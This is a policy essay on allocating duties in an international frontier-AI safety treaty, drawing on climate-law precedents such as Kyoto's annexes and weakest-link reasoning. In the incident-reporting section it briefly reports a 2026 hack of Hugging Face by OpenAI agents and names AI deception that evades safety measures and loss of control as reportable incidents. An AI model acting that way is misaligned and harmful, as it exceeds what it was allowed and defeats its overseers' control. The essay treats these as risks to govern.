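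A state that catches up would therefore acquire its share of "historical" responsibility almost at once. Suppose that China performs a fifth as much AI computation each year as the United States, and that American computation grows 3.3-fold a year. If China then draws level, it will account for about 43 per cent of the two countries' cumulative total after one year of parity and 48 per cent after two. Brazil expected the equivalent adjustment for warming to take 125 years. Basing duties on past contribution would therefore not protect China for long, even if it appeals as an opening argument.

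The leaders still benefit from their early start. The United Nations panel notes that access to frontier models is becoming more important for producing the next generation of them, so an early lead helps to sustain itself. Leading developers also did most to create the race, and other countries bear some of the risk without having chosen it. This real grievance supports a duty to pay for safeguards, or to share benefits and access. But it does not support letting a trailing state take the same risks, since building a second dangerous model would not repair the unfairness of the first.

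A drafter can address much of this grievance without mentioning history by placing the duty on those who now hold the largest share of the technology and its revenues. Most of the money would still come from the same states and companies, and the text would avoid the language of liability that the United States has rejected since 1992.

### Capability and need at the frontier

Capability carries over best from climate to AI, partly because the ability to create the risk and the ability to reduce it coincide more closely for AI. In climate law, capability means the ability to pay for and organise emission cuts. In frontier AI, a country with the chips, engineers and money to build a dangerous model also has something to inspect and restrain. But a wealthy state with no frontier developers can contribute money and has no large training runs to control, so a draft agreement may need one measure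 of capability for financial duties and another for safety duties.

Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, cite CBDR as a precedent for linking states' duties to their capabilities. They reason from duties such as providing health care and social security, which poor states cannot fulfil to the same extent as rich ones. That reasoning makes sense for duties that cost money, such as evaluating AI systems. It does not carry over to a duty to refrain from frontier training runs, because a government that can afford a run is also able not to start it.

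On this ground, China belongs with the leaders or close behind them. According to the United Nations panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. China can still point to its developing-country status under the climate convention, but the Court's reasoning favours looking at present circumstances instead. Xue's objection suggests that Beijing might reply by asking who decided that China is in this group, and by what criteria. The best answer would be to write the criteria into the agreement and apply them to every state, including the United States.

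Basing duties on capability also partly answers the charge that they are meant to contain trailing states, since the heaviest duties fall on the states that are ahead. But if duties increase at each step towards the frontier, a trailing state takes on new ones because it is succeeding, and may see them as a penalty for catching up. A drafter can reduce this effect by tying the extra duties to a fixed level of capability that the leader has already passed, so that the leader is already complying with them.

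Allocating duties by need favours most of the world's states, but need is a poor measure of frontier risk. A model is no safer because its developer works in a country with a low average income. The Greenhouse Development Rights calculation gave China about a fifth of the American share in 2010. An AI agreement that allocated restraint by a similar formula would require comparatively little of a state close to the frontier.

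Even so, the framework's threshold is an idea worth keeping, because it protects poor people while still requiring the rich minority in a poor country to contribute. The AI equivalent would exempt uses of AI that meet basic needs, such as health services, schools and advice for farmers, while a frontier laboratory in the same country would have the same safety duties as one in California. Need is also a good reason for assistance. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

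### Dividing a duty of 100 units

Suppose an agreement requires 100 units of effort, such as money for a common inspection body. Computing power is one measure of capability, and the first row of the table below uses the United Nations panel's 2025 split for the 500 largest known AI clusters. The number of notable models is another measure, and the panel's counts for 2025 convert to shares of about 55, 33 and 12 per cent. The United States has roughly 4 per cent of the world's population and China 17 per cent.

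| Basis for dividing 100 units | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale computing power | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Notable AI models in 2025 | 55 | 33 | 12 |
| Population | 4 | 17 | 79 |

Moving from computing power to population as the measure cuts the American share from 75 units to 4 and raises the combined share of all countries except the United States and China from 10 to 79. China's share hardly changes, so it has little stake in that choice. It has much more reason to care about the choice between chips and models, since moving from chips to models more than doubles its share.

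The computing figures have two weaknesses. They cover only known clusters, so they understate the share of any country hosting a secret one. They also assign each cluster to the country where it is located, so an American company's data centre abroad counts towards the host country's total, even if Americans own the chips and decide what to train on them.

Dividing a burden by population is unfair because it taxes every person the same amount, whether they live in Norway or Niger. Yet in climate policy, some advocates for developing countries favour equal emissions shares per person. Nitin Desai, deputy head of the 1992 Rio conference, argues for them in *Case Remains for 'Common but Differentiated Responsibility' in Climate Mitigation* (The India Forum, 2025). India emitted eight times as much carbon dioxide as Australia in 2023, but 2.1 tonnes per person compared with Australia's 14.5.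 Desai proposes that countries plan to keep average emissions to 3 tonnes per person a year until they reach net zero. He leaves out past emissions because industrialised countries will not accept responsibility for them.

Desai is dividing an allowance, while the table divides a burden, so the same measure has opposite effects in the two cases. If the 100 units were permission to use computing power for large training runs, a split by population would give the United States 4 and everyone outside the two leading countries 79. A split by existing computing power would give the United States 75. This second split would be grandfathering, and trailing states could fairly call it containment. A draft that refers to "shares based on computing capacity" without stating what is being shared could therefore give the leader either the largest burden or the largest allowance.

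Countries with a tenth of the chips could not use most of a 79-unit allowance. They might raise money by selling the rest, but the buyers would most likely be the developers closest to the frontier.

A capability measure such as computing power or national income is a defensible basis for dividing inspection costs, with need as a reason to excuse the poorest states from paying. China, for example, could pay 15 per cent of the budget, and other states could make up any shortfall. A ban on a particular kind of training run cannot be divided this way, because a state cannot comply with only a percentage of it.

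## Deciding which duties must be the same for everyone

An agreement can let one state do less if other states can make up the difference. They usually can with climate change, but often cannot with the most dangerous AI models. This is the main structural difference between the two problems, and it determines which duties belong in the *common floor*, the set of duties from which no party is exempt.

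### Totals and weakest links

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how separate efforts combine to produce a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed. The amount available is the sum of all contributions under the *summation* rule, and the smallest single contribution under the *weakest-link* rule. If three villages on a low island build stretches of sea wall 5, 5 and 2 metres high, the island has 2 metres of protection.

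The economist Scott Barrett applied these categories to international problems. His book *Why cooperate?* has separate chapters on "aggregate efforts" and "weakest links". In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he put greenhouse gas emissions under summation, because cuts have the same effect wherever they take place. His clearest weakest-link case was disease eradication, which fails if a single country does not eliminate the disease.

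Suppose a climate agreement exempts states that produce 4 per cent of the world's emissions. If the aim is to halve the world total and the exempt states' emissions stay level, the other states must cut their own by about 52 per cent instead of 50. That extra cut is small, and the other states can make it.

A dangerous AI model is different because one failure may be enough. In 2024 a group of scientists meeting in Venice warned that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. If that is right, what matters is the chance that at least one developer has a disaster. Call developer *i*'s chance of a disaster in a given year pᵢ. The chance of at least one disaster is then:

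1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Each term (1 − pᵢ) is the chance that one developer gets through the year safely. Multiplying the terms gives the chance that every developer does, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one does not.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If four frontier developers each carry a 1 per cent risk, their combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent. If an exemption lets one of them drop its precautions and its risk rises to 10 per cent, the combined risk becomes 1 − (0.99³ × 0.90), or 12.7 per cent. The other three cannot compensate for this increase. If they halve their own risks, the combined risk falls only to 11.3 per cent, and if they stop work altogether it is still 10 per cent.

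Multiplying the terms assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful because developers use similar methods and may share the same blind spots. But the comparison holds however the risks are linked, because the total risk from four developers at 1 per cent each is at most 4 per cent, while the total for any group that includes a developer at 10 per cent is at least 10 per cent.

The 3.9 per cent is also very close to four times 1 per cent. For small probabilities the formula is nearly the same as addition, so the real contrast with climate is in how large one party's share can become. A country's emissions depend largely on the size of its economy, and a state with 4 per cent of the world total will not have 75 per cent next year. The exempt developer went from a quarter of the total risk to about three-quarters just by becoming careless. (It also follows that exempting a *large*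 emitter is expensive, even though emissions are additive.)

Theft fits the weakest-link rule more closely, because a thief can choose the target. If five data centres hold copies of a model and one has poor security, that one determines how hard the model is to steal.

Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than summation goods, because anyone who falls short lowers the result for everyone, including themselves, and others can't make up the difference. Smallpox eradication fits this fairly well. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to finish, since it could then stop paying for vaccination.

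Frontier AI may give the last holdout the opposite incentive, because a state that refuses a limit every other state has accepted has the frontier to itself. A government that expected a loss of control to kill its own citizens might hold back anyway, but one that doubted the danger would see mostly the advantage of refusing. Barrett has another chapter on "mutual restraint", and a limit on dangerous training fits that category as well as weakest links, because every state able to break the limit has to hold back and each has a reason not to.

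### Mixed harms and states far from the frontier

Many of AI's harms are cumulative. Data centres add to emissions through their energy use, and job losses and everyday fraud grow with the number of employers and criminals who use AI. If a small state regulates these harms badly, most of the damage stays within its borders or adds a little to the world total.

A harm can be enormous and still be additive. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030, if governments and companies carry on as usual. The study counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, and a million frauds of $100,000 each would add up to that figure.

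In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out that many immediate safety problems appear first at the local or regional level. Rules on nuclear safety, aviation and food also began nationally and became international later. For AI harms that appear first locally or regionally, something like the climate model could work, with poorer states doing less or starting later.

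The other half of the objection is that most trailing states cannot build a frontier model, so exempting them adds little risk. This is correct for present risk. If the four developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year, the total chance is 3.9 per cent. Adding 100 exempt states, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, raises it to 4.0 per cent.

But the exemption is worth just as little to those states, and it could quickly become a serious problem. If one of the 100 later hosted a careless frontier developer with a 10 per cent risk, the total would be about 14 per cent, and the other parties would have to negotiate the removal of a right they had granted in writing. States are much more likely to accept a limit before they have an industry that it would hurt.

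Barrett warned in 2006 that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for a weakest-link good, because success requires every state and any state can stay out. Eradicating a disease requires every state, but a treaty on frontier AI currently needs only the far smaller group of states that have the chips, the developers or copies of the models. Such a treaty is therefore more practical today than it will be if that group grows.

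Some experts from trailing states already accept that regulatory gaps are dangerous. Most of the writing group for the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) came from Chinese institutions, and its co-leads came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge. The paper warns that a regulatory gap in any one country could become a global risk. It calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. It also recommends that responsibilities vary with a country's development and technological capacity, and cites the climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities as a precedent. The two positions are compatible as long as they apply to different duties.

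### A test for each duty

For every duty in a draft, the drafter can ask: **if one state fell short, could the others make up for it by doing more?** If they could, the duty can differ between states. If they could not, it belongs in the common floor. Applied to the main duties an AI agreement might contain, the test gives this result:

| Duty | The same for every party | Can differ |
|---|---|---|
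| Limits on dangerous training | The ceiling and its starting date | Nothing in the limit itself |
| Security of model weights | The standard for any site holding a dangerous model | Who pays |
| Incident reporting | Fast notice of serious incidents | Routine reports |
| Inspection | Access to any site that could break the limits | Number of visits, and who pays |
| Domestic regulation | A law that binds companies to the duties above | Rules on jobs, consumers, energy and everyday misuse |
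| Finance | Nothing | The amount, which can be zero |

An AI agreement would apply the same limit to every state but vary the financial duties and most of the paperwork. This is nearly the reverse of the climate convention, whose emissions aim applies only to industrialised states.

A ceiling on dangerous training has to start on the same date everywhere, because a state with a later date would be exempt until then. Blomquist and colleagues worry that talk of collective responsibility could make leading developers and their governments less accountable. A common ceiling need not have that effect, because its burden would fall most heavily on the states with the most large-scale training. They would have the most to restrain and the most sites to open to inspectors.

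Poor states find it harder to secure model weights because security costs money. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that a developer that secures its models bears the cost while society gets most of the benefit. The draft need not excuse poor states if it forbids any site to hold a dangerous model until the site meets the standard. A government that can't afford the security can comply by refusing to host the model, and other parties can fund the security if they want the model hosted there.

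The same standard would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of any model above the danger threshold, since anyone could then get them without stealing them. In practice, this would affect some countries more than others, since China and Pakistan both favour open-source models. The rule is defensible only if the threshold is high enough to allow most open models.

A duty to report AI incidents would fail if it covered only a closed list of types, because the next serious incident may be of a new type. This happened in public health with the disease SARS. When it broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and other countries lost time to prepare. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods chapter points out that China had no legal duty to report it, because the International Health Regulations then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Governments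 have since revised the regulations.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a broader definition of a reportable incident. It includes theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, deception that gets around safety measures, and significant loss of control, all to be reported within about 72 hours. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents would probably have qualified. A small ministry could send a short notice within 72 hours if it had help with the full analysis later. Routine reports on national AI policy can differ between countries.

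Every state has to accept inspection, because if nobody can check a limit, only honest states will keep to it. An agreement that inspected trailing states but trusted the leaders would also come close to proving the charge that it is meant to contain the trailing states. The number of visits can depend on how many relevant sites a country has, so a country with no large data centres might never be inspected.

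What inspectors check matters as much as whom they inspect. From the 1920s, governments negotiated limits on the oil that tankers could release into the sea, but they couldn't enforce them effectively. In the 1970s, a convention known as MARPOL instead required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which port officials could check. Barrett reported perfect compliance, and by 2003 the convention's parties had almost 97 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage. The AI equivalent would be to define the ceiling by something outsiders can observe, such as the chips in a data centre and how long they ran, even if that is a cruder measure of danger than the model's abilities.

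Only some domestic regulation has to be the same in every country. Treaties bind states, but companies do most of the frontier training, so every party needs a law that applies the limits to companies on its territory. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes national rules that depend on the amount of computing power involved. These could include risk assessments, approval before training, reports on data-centre use and checks before release. An international agency would harmonise and monitor the rules. A country with no large data centres would need only a short law. Rules on automated hiring or chatbots for children can differ freely, because weak rules in one country don't make another country's rules less effective.

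A rich state can pay a poor one's share of the money, but the results that money buys may not add up across states in the same way. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, observed that some countries could not eliminate the disease alone, so everyone's success depended on aid to them. Eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world and needed only about $98 million in outside help, but voluntary contributions came in slowly. About a third of the outside help came from contributions that the World Health Assembly had voted to make compulsory.

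For AI, there is a case for compulsory contributions wherever a funding shortfall would leave a duty that applies to everyone unmet, for example because nobody can pay for an inspection visit. Training courses and public data centres can rely on voluntary funds because a shortfall there would not have that effect.

A draft could leave safety research out of the minimum duties that apply to everyone. Hirshleifer's third category, the *best-shot* good, depends on the largest single effort, and a safety method discovered in one laboratory could protect people everywhere. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety work also makes models more capable, which complicates sharing it.

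### Whether states already owe a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction. If they are right, part of the minimum duties for all states already exists, and a drafter could present the minimum as a way of carrying out that existing duty. This might reassure governments that dislike new ones.

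They start from the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible damage. It appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which also contains CBDR. In their view, it has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technology, and is now a general principle of international law.

The UN Human Rights Committee holds that the right to life also requires states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats that never materialise. The duty covers dangers that private companies create and harm that crosses borders. For dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision, and these requirements would suit frontier AI laboratories quite well.

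Druzin and colleagues also cite legal sources that weigh against their argument. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively ruled that precaution was a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that precaution applied only to the environment. In a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to life. The favourable rulings mostly concern familiar hazards such as reservoirs, waste sites and rising seas, and a court might hesitate to extend them to a danger whose existence experts still dispute.

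Principle 15 is also hard to use as a basis for identical duties, because it requires states to apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so their duties would again differ. The human-rights argument has a similar limit, since governments may choose how to protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of AI regulation open. At most, their argument could establish that a state with frontier developers must assess and supervise them. It provides no ceiling, security standard or reporting deadline, so a treaty would have to set those.

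The treaty's structure can also accidentally let some states escape the common floor. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends a general convention on shared objectives, followed by separate protocols on urgent problems, including one on global safety and security risks. This would let governments agree on principles quickly, but states can usually join a convention without joining its protocols. If the limit on dangerous training were in a protocol, a frontier-capable trailing state could take part in the convention and receive its benefits without ever accepting the limit. The drafter should either put the floor in the convention itself or reserve the convention's money and technology for states that have joined the safety protocol.

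## Sorting states by a fixed list: the Kyoto Protocol

After setting the minimum obligations for all states, a drafter must decide which states get a lighter version of the rest. The most direct method is to list states by name. Climate negotiators did this in 1992, and in Kyoto five years later they gave almost every state on the list a numerical target. Any government could look up its obligations, but the list was badly out of date before the first target year began.

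### How states got onto the list

Negotiators chose the Annex I countries by group, without measuring anything. They took the countries that then belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, and added formerly communist countries in Europe. The OECD members also went into Annex II, so they had to pay. *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012) quotes the environmental governance scholar Joyeeta Gupta, who called the division "amateurish" because it had no clear criteria.

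Borrowing a club's membership list avoided an argument over which countries counted as developed. The biodiversity convention, which governments signed at the same Rio conference, left its list of developed countries to the first meeting of its parties. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates preparing for that meeting had no definitive list to start from and had to compare lists from the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and the ozone treaty.

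Using OECD membership as a shortcut produced odd cases, several of which appear in *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023). Turkey had belonged to the OECD since 1961, so it went into both annexes. Formally, it had to help finance Saudi Arabia, whose income per head was about twice its own. Singapore, Israel, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates stayed off the list. So did Mexico and South Korea, which joined the OECD a few years too late. OECD membership had largely determined the duties of the countries already in Annex I, but when the EU argued in 1997 that every OECD member should take on commitments, Mexico answered that belonging to another organisation had no bearing on its duties under the convention.

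### From the Berlin Mandate to Annex B

At their first conference, held in Berlin in the spring of 1995, the parties to the climate convention agreed that the aim of returning industrialised countries' emissions to 1990 levels was "not adequate", and launched talks on numerical limits for Annex I. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000) recounts that their decision, the Berlin Mandate, also specified that the talks should "not introduce any new commitments" for non-Annex I parties. Negotiators therefore knew who would be exempt before they discussed any targets. They later deleted a draft article on voluntary commitments for non-Annex I parties.

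The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 has its own list, Annex B, which is nearly the same as Annex I but gives each party a target for its average emissions in 2008–2012. Together the targets came to a cut of about 5 per cent from the baseline, which was usually 1990.

| Party | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | −8% | Met its shared target |
| United States | −7% | Never ratified |
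| Canada | −6% | Withdrew in December 2012 |
| Japan | −6% | Complied by using credits |
| Russia | 0% | Complied with a large surplus |
| Australia | +8% | Complied |

The Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets did not come from a formula. Iceland could increase its emissions by 10 per cent and Norway by 1 per cent, while New Zealand and Ukraine had to hold theirs level.

Each target set a country's emissions allowance. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its baseline year and had a target of −8 per cent could emit 92 million tonnes a year, or 460 million over the five years. If it emitted more, it could buy unused allowances from another Annex B country or earn credits by paying for emission cuts abroad. A group of countries could also pool their targets, as the EU's members did.

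### How the exemption lost the United States

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, named after its sponsors, Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The senators set two conditions for any new climate agreement:

1. It must not give Annex I parties new commitments unless developing countries also accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" to limit or reduce emissions in the same compliance period.
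2. It must not seriously harm the American economy.

The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and 95 of the 100 had just voted for its conditions. American negotiators had accepted the Berlin Mandate two years earlier, and the mandate ruled out what the first condition required, so no text within the mandate could satisfy the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 and never submitted it for a vote, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

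It is hard to know whether Chinese and Indian targets would have changed the outcome, because the second condition gave senators a separate reason to refuse. The first condition was milder than people often remember. It ruled out leaving a group of large economies with no scheduled limit, but it did not require equal targets or the same kind of target. A ceiling that let China's emissions grow for another decade would arguably have met it.

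The American refusal nearly kept the protocol from entering into force. Article 25 required ratification by 55 parties, including Annex I parties that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, Russia's ratification became crucial, according to Morel and Shishlov's *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (2014). The protocol did not enter into force until 2005.

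Canada ratified the protocol, but its emissions then exceeded its target. It gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011, with effect a year later, according to a note to the United Nations' *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*. It left 16 days before the first period ended, so it never faced the penalty for exceeding its target. Japan had already announced that it would accept no obligation for a second period, and Russia also declined. According to *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime*, these governments made their decisions mainly because the United States was absent and the exempt economies were producing a growing share of emissions.

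### Why the list hardly moved

Amending an annex follows the same procedure as amending the convention. The parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, three-quarters of those present and voting can adopt the change, but it binds only the parties that accept it. If all 198 current parties voted, 50 could block an amendment, and the Group of 77 has more than twice that many members.

The parties also cannot add a state to the list without its consent. When they agreed at Kyoto in December 1997 to add six European states, their decision noted that "the Parties concerned have granted their approval", according to the UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention*. Two of the six, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, replaced Czechoslovakia. The publisher's notes to the United Nations text show only two additions since then, Malta in 2010 and Cyprus in 2013, both already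 EU members. Annex I now has 42 countries and the EU.

Turkey wanted to be removed from Annexes I and II of the convention. At Kyoto, Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed deleting it from both, arguing that it was only a medium-developed country with low emissions by Annex I standards. The EU and Australia wanted Turkey to promise some commitments first, and other governments worried about the precedent. The parties reached a compromise in 2001, nine years after the convention opened for signature. Turkey came off Annex II, so it would not have to help fund developing countries, but it stayed in Annex I and the parties recognized its "special circumstances". It ratified the convention in 2004 and joined the protocol in 2009. Even then it had no emission target, because it had not been a party to the convention when negotiators wrote Annex B.

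In 1998 Kazakhstan and Argentina offered to take on emission targets, but other developing countries stopped them. Castro and colleagues report that the opponents feared a precedent that would lead to commitments for everyone. Kazakhstan kept trying, and in Doha in 2012 the parties adopted an amendment that gave it a target for 2013–2020. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

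*The road less travelled* (Depledge 2009) discusses both cases and attributes the difficulty of moving between annexes to onerous procedures, contentious politics and concern for the environment. Depledge wanted easier rules for amending Annex B so that willing states could join. Such rules would have helped Kazakhstan, but they would not have solved the problem of states that were content to stay where they were.

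Listed states found it easier to get their duties relaxed than to change groups. Iceland argued that a single new smelter or factory could push a very small economy over its emissions target. In 2001 it won the right to exclude emissions from such projects from its total, up to 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Only Iceland and Monaco gave notice that they would use the rule.

The list may also have divided governments further. Castro and colleagues coded each statement in records of the climate talks from December 2007 to December 2009 in which one country openly supported another's position. They then compared Annex I countries with otherwise similar countries outside the annex. Membership affected whom a country supported, even after they adjusted for wealth and other characteristics. They attribute this partly to incentives, since states that share an exemption have a reason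 to defend it together, and states without one have a reason to attack it. The comparison can adjust only for measured differences, and public support is not the same as a vote. Still, the pattern fits what happened to Argentina and Kazakhstan.

China was by far the most important state that did not move. It overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006, two years before Kyoto's first target year, and it never had a Kyoto target. The convention neither defines "developing country" nor lists the countries that qualify, so in practice the category has consisted of every party outside Annex I, including China. There are no criteria that China had to meet to enter the category or could now fail to meet. As a non-Annex I party, it has lighter duties and can receive climate finance without having to provide any. The International Court of Justice has since said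 that a state's status can change, but nobody can add China to Annex I without its approval.

### What the targets achieved

All 36 states that took part throughout the first period complied with their targets. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked each state's final emissions and credit transactions against its target. Nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more at home than their targets allowed and made up the difference with credits from elsewhere. Together, the 36 beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year.

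Compliance with the targets can't show that they caused the cuts. Morel and Shishlov calculated in 2014 that the 36 states promised a cut of 4 per cent and delivered 24 per cent. But emissions in the formerly communist economies had collapsed along with their industry before 1997, and that fall equalled 18.5 per cent of the whole group's baseline emissions. About three-quarters of the group's cut therefore came before the protocol was adopted. The collapse also left Russia and its neighbours with surplus allowances to sell. The financial crisis of 2008–2009 then cut emissions further, and some production moved abroad.

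Morel and Shishlov also considered what would have happened if the targets had taken the collapse into account. The 36 would have needed a cut of 22.5 per cent instead of 4. Leaving aside forests and land use, they would have missed it by only 32 million tonnes a year, out of emissions of more than 9 billion. If the United States and Canada had also taken part, the shortfall would have been about 1.2 billion tonnes a year. So the targets could have been demanding for the group as a whole, but only if the United States had taken part and the post-Soviet surplus had been removed.

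To measure the targets' effect, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without them. *The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) does this with a generalised synthetic control method, which finds how emissions in countries with and without targets moved together before the treaty, then uses the later emissions of the countries without targets to predict the others. If the method predicts that a country's emissions will rise by 5 per cent and they fall by 2 per cent, the gap is the estimated effect. Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success* reports that Maamoun found emissions in ratifying countries were about 7 per cent below the no-Kyoto estimate.

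*Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, by Almer and Winkler, used a similar method with less encouraging results. It found very little evidence that the targets reduced carbon dioxide emissions in the major emitters that had them, and warned that country-level evaluations are prone to error. One reason for caution is that the countries without targets are not a clean comparison. If a factory moves from Germany to China, German emissions fall, while the rise in Chinese emissions raises the prediction of what Germany would have emitted without a target. Germany's target then looks more effective, even though global emissions have not fallen.

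Evidence about a particular policy is easier to interpret. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimated that the EU's carbon market cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent, compared with what they would have been without it. That is almost half the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto. The market might have existed without the protocol, so not all of the reduction can be credited to Kyoto, but the estimate does show that government policy, and not only recession, reduced emissions in listed countries.

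The targets probably had a modest effect on emissions, somewhere between very little and about 7 per cent, within a much larger fall that had other causes. Compliance cost the EU less than 0.1 per cent of its GDP, according to Climate Strategies, a research network, a quarter to a tenth of what many experts had expected. This low cost casts some doubt on the senators' fear of serious economic harm, although the United States was well above its target and would have had to cut more emissions or buy more credits.

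None of this could have stopped world emissions from growing, because the 36 states accounted for only 24 per cent of the total in 2010. With the United States and Canada, the share would have been 39 per cent. Most of the growth was in countries that the list exempted.

### An AI list drawn up in 2023

Suppose governments had agreed in 2023, the year of the first international AI safety summit, on a list of states with heavier AI duties. What would be wrong with that list by late 2026?

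If they had copied the 1992 method and sorted states by OECD membership, the list would have been wrong on the day they signed it. In 2023 the OECD had 38 members, including Colombia, Costa Rica and Greece, but not China. China, the main trailing state capable of frontier AI, would have had the lighter duties and could have kept them for as long as it liked.

A list based on AI output would have started out better and aged quickly. At the time, Stanford HAI counted 61 notable AI models from American institutions in 2023, 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. Anyone sorting states by those figures would have ranked the EU above China. By the UN scientific panel's count for 2025, China had more than twice as many as all countries except the United States put together. It had gone from about a quarter of the American count to about three-fifths in two years. (The two counts may not use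 identical criteria, and a count of models is a rough guide to how dangerous any of them is.)

Computing capacity would have been no safer as a basis for a fixed list. Stanford HAI reports that the world's stock of AI computing has grown 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about 36-fold between late 2023 and late 2026, so a list based on who owned capacity in 2023 would have reflected the ownership of only about 3 per cent of the 2026 stock.

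Such a list would still have correctly placed the United States at the top and most other states far below it. Its mistakes would have been among the few states near the dividing line, which are the most important ones to classify correctly in an AI agreement.

Such a mistake would be politically hard to correct. If China were exempt, it would share an interest in resisting changes with well over a hundred exempt states that have no frontier developers, because those changes might one day apply to them too. Turkey's case took nine years to settle. Moving a much more powerful state into a group with heavier obligations against its wishes could take longer than the ranking of AI developers has ever stayed stable.

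### What a list is still good for

The first serious argument for a fixed list is that it encourages states to join. The protocol ended up with 192 parties, most of which had no target. Those without targets took part in its meetings and could host the projects that earned credits for listed countries. Joining was easier for them because it required little that they had not already accepted under the convention. Kyoto is therefore good evidence that a list encourages exempt states to join, but weak evidence that they will accept real limits later.

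The list also gave exempt states a firm claim on the leaders. Bangladesh can name the 23 Annex II countries that, along with the EU, owe money under Article 4.3. If the convention had asked for payments from "countries in a position to do so", each rich government could have decided that it was not. Assigning targets by name had the same advantage, because we can determine whether Croatia met its target without first settling whether Croatia counts as developed.

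A list that puts the leaders in the group with heavier duties would partly answer the containment charge for states far from the frontier, because the leaders would visibly carry the extra duties. It would not get anyone more chips or give China a reason to accept a limit that applies to everyone.

A list therefore makes most sense in the parts of an AI agreement where an error would affect finances but not safety. It could name the states that must fund inspections, or those that must file detailed annual reports. If the list were a few years out of date, some states would pay too little and others too much. The limit on dangerous training would apply to all parties, so it would not need a list. This would also come much closer to meeting the first Byrd–Hagel condition than Kyoto did, because China would have a scheduled commitment from the same date as the United States.

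A drafter who uses a list can also avoid Kyoto's worst procedural mistake by giving the list an end date. Annex I continues until enough parties agree to change it, so the states that benefit from it can keep it by refusing to agree. If an AI list expired after two years, the states that benefited from it would need votes to renew it. The text would have to specify what happens if the parties fail to agree on a new list, because an expired list with no default would release the leading states from their extra duties. One workable default is that every state with a frontier developer takes on the heavier duties until the parties adopt a new list.

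## Letting states set their own duties: the Paris Agreement

Under Kyoto, the parties could not give a state heavier duties without its consent. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments openly accepted this limit and let each state set its own emissions target and change it later. That brought China and India into the same system as Europe and, for a time, the United States. In exchange, governments gave up any means of ensuring that the targets together would cut emissions enough.

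### From Copenhagen to Paris

The method predates the Paris Agreement. In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen but failed to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first period. On the last day President Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out a short text, the Copenhagen Accord, under which each country would choose its own pledge. Developed countries would list emission targets in one appendix, and developing countries would list planned actions in another. Several governments objected to a deal that a few leaders had made in private, so the conference only "took note" of it. Dozens of states sent in pledges anyway, including the United States and China, neither of which had a binding Kyoto target.

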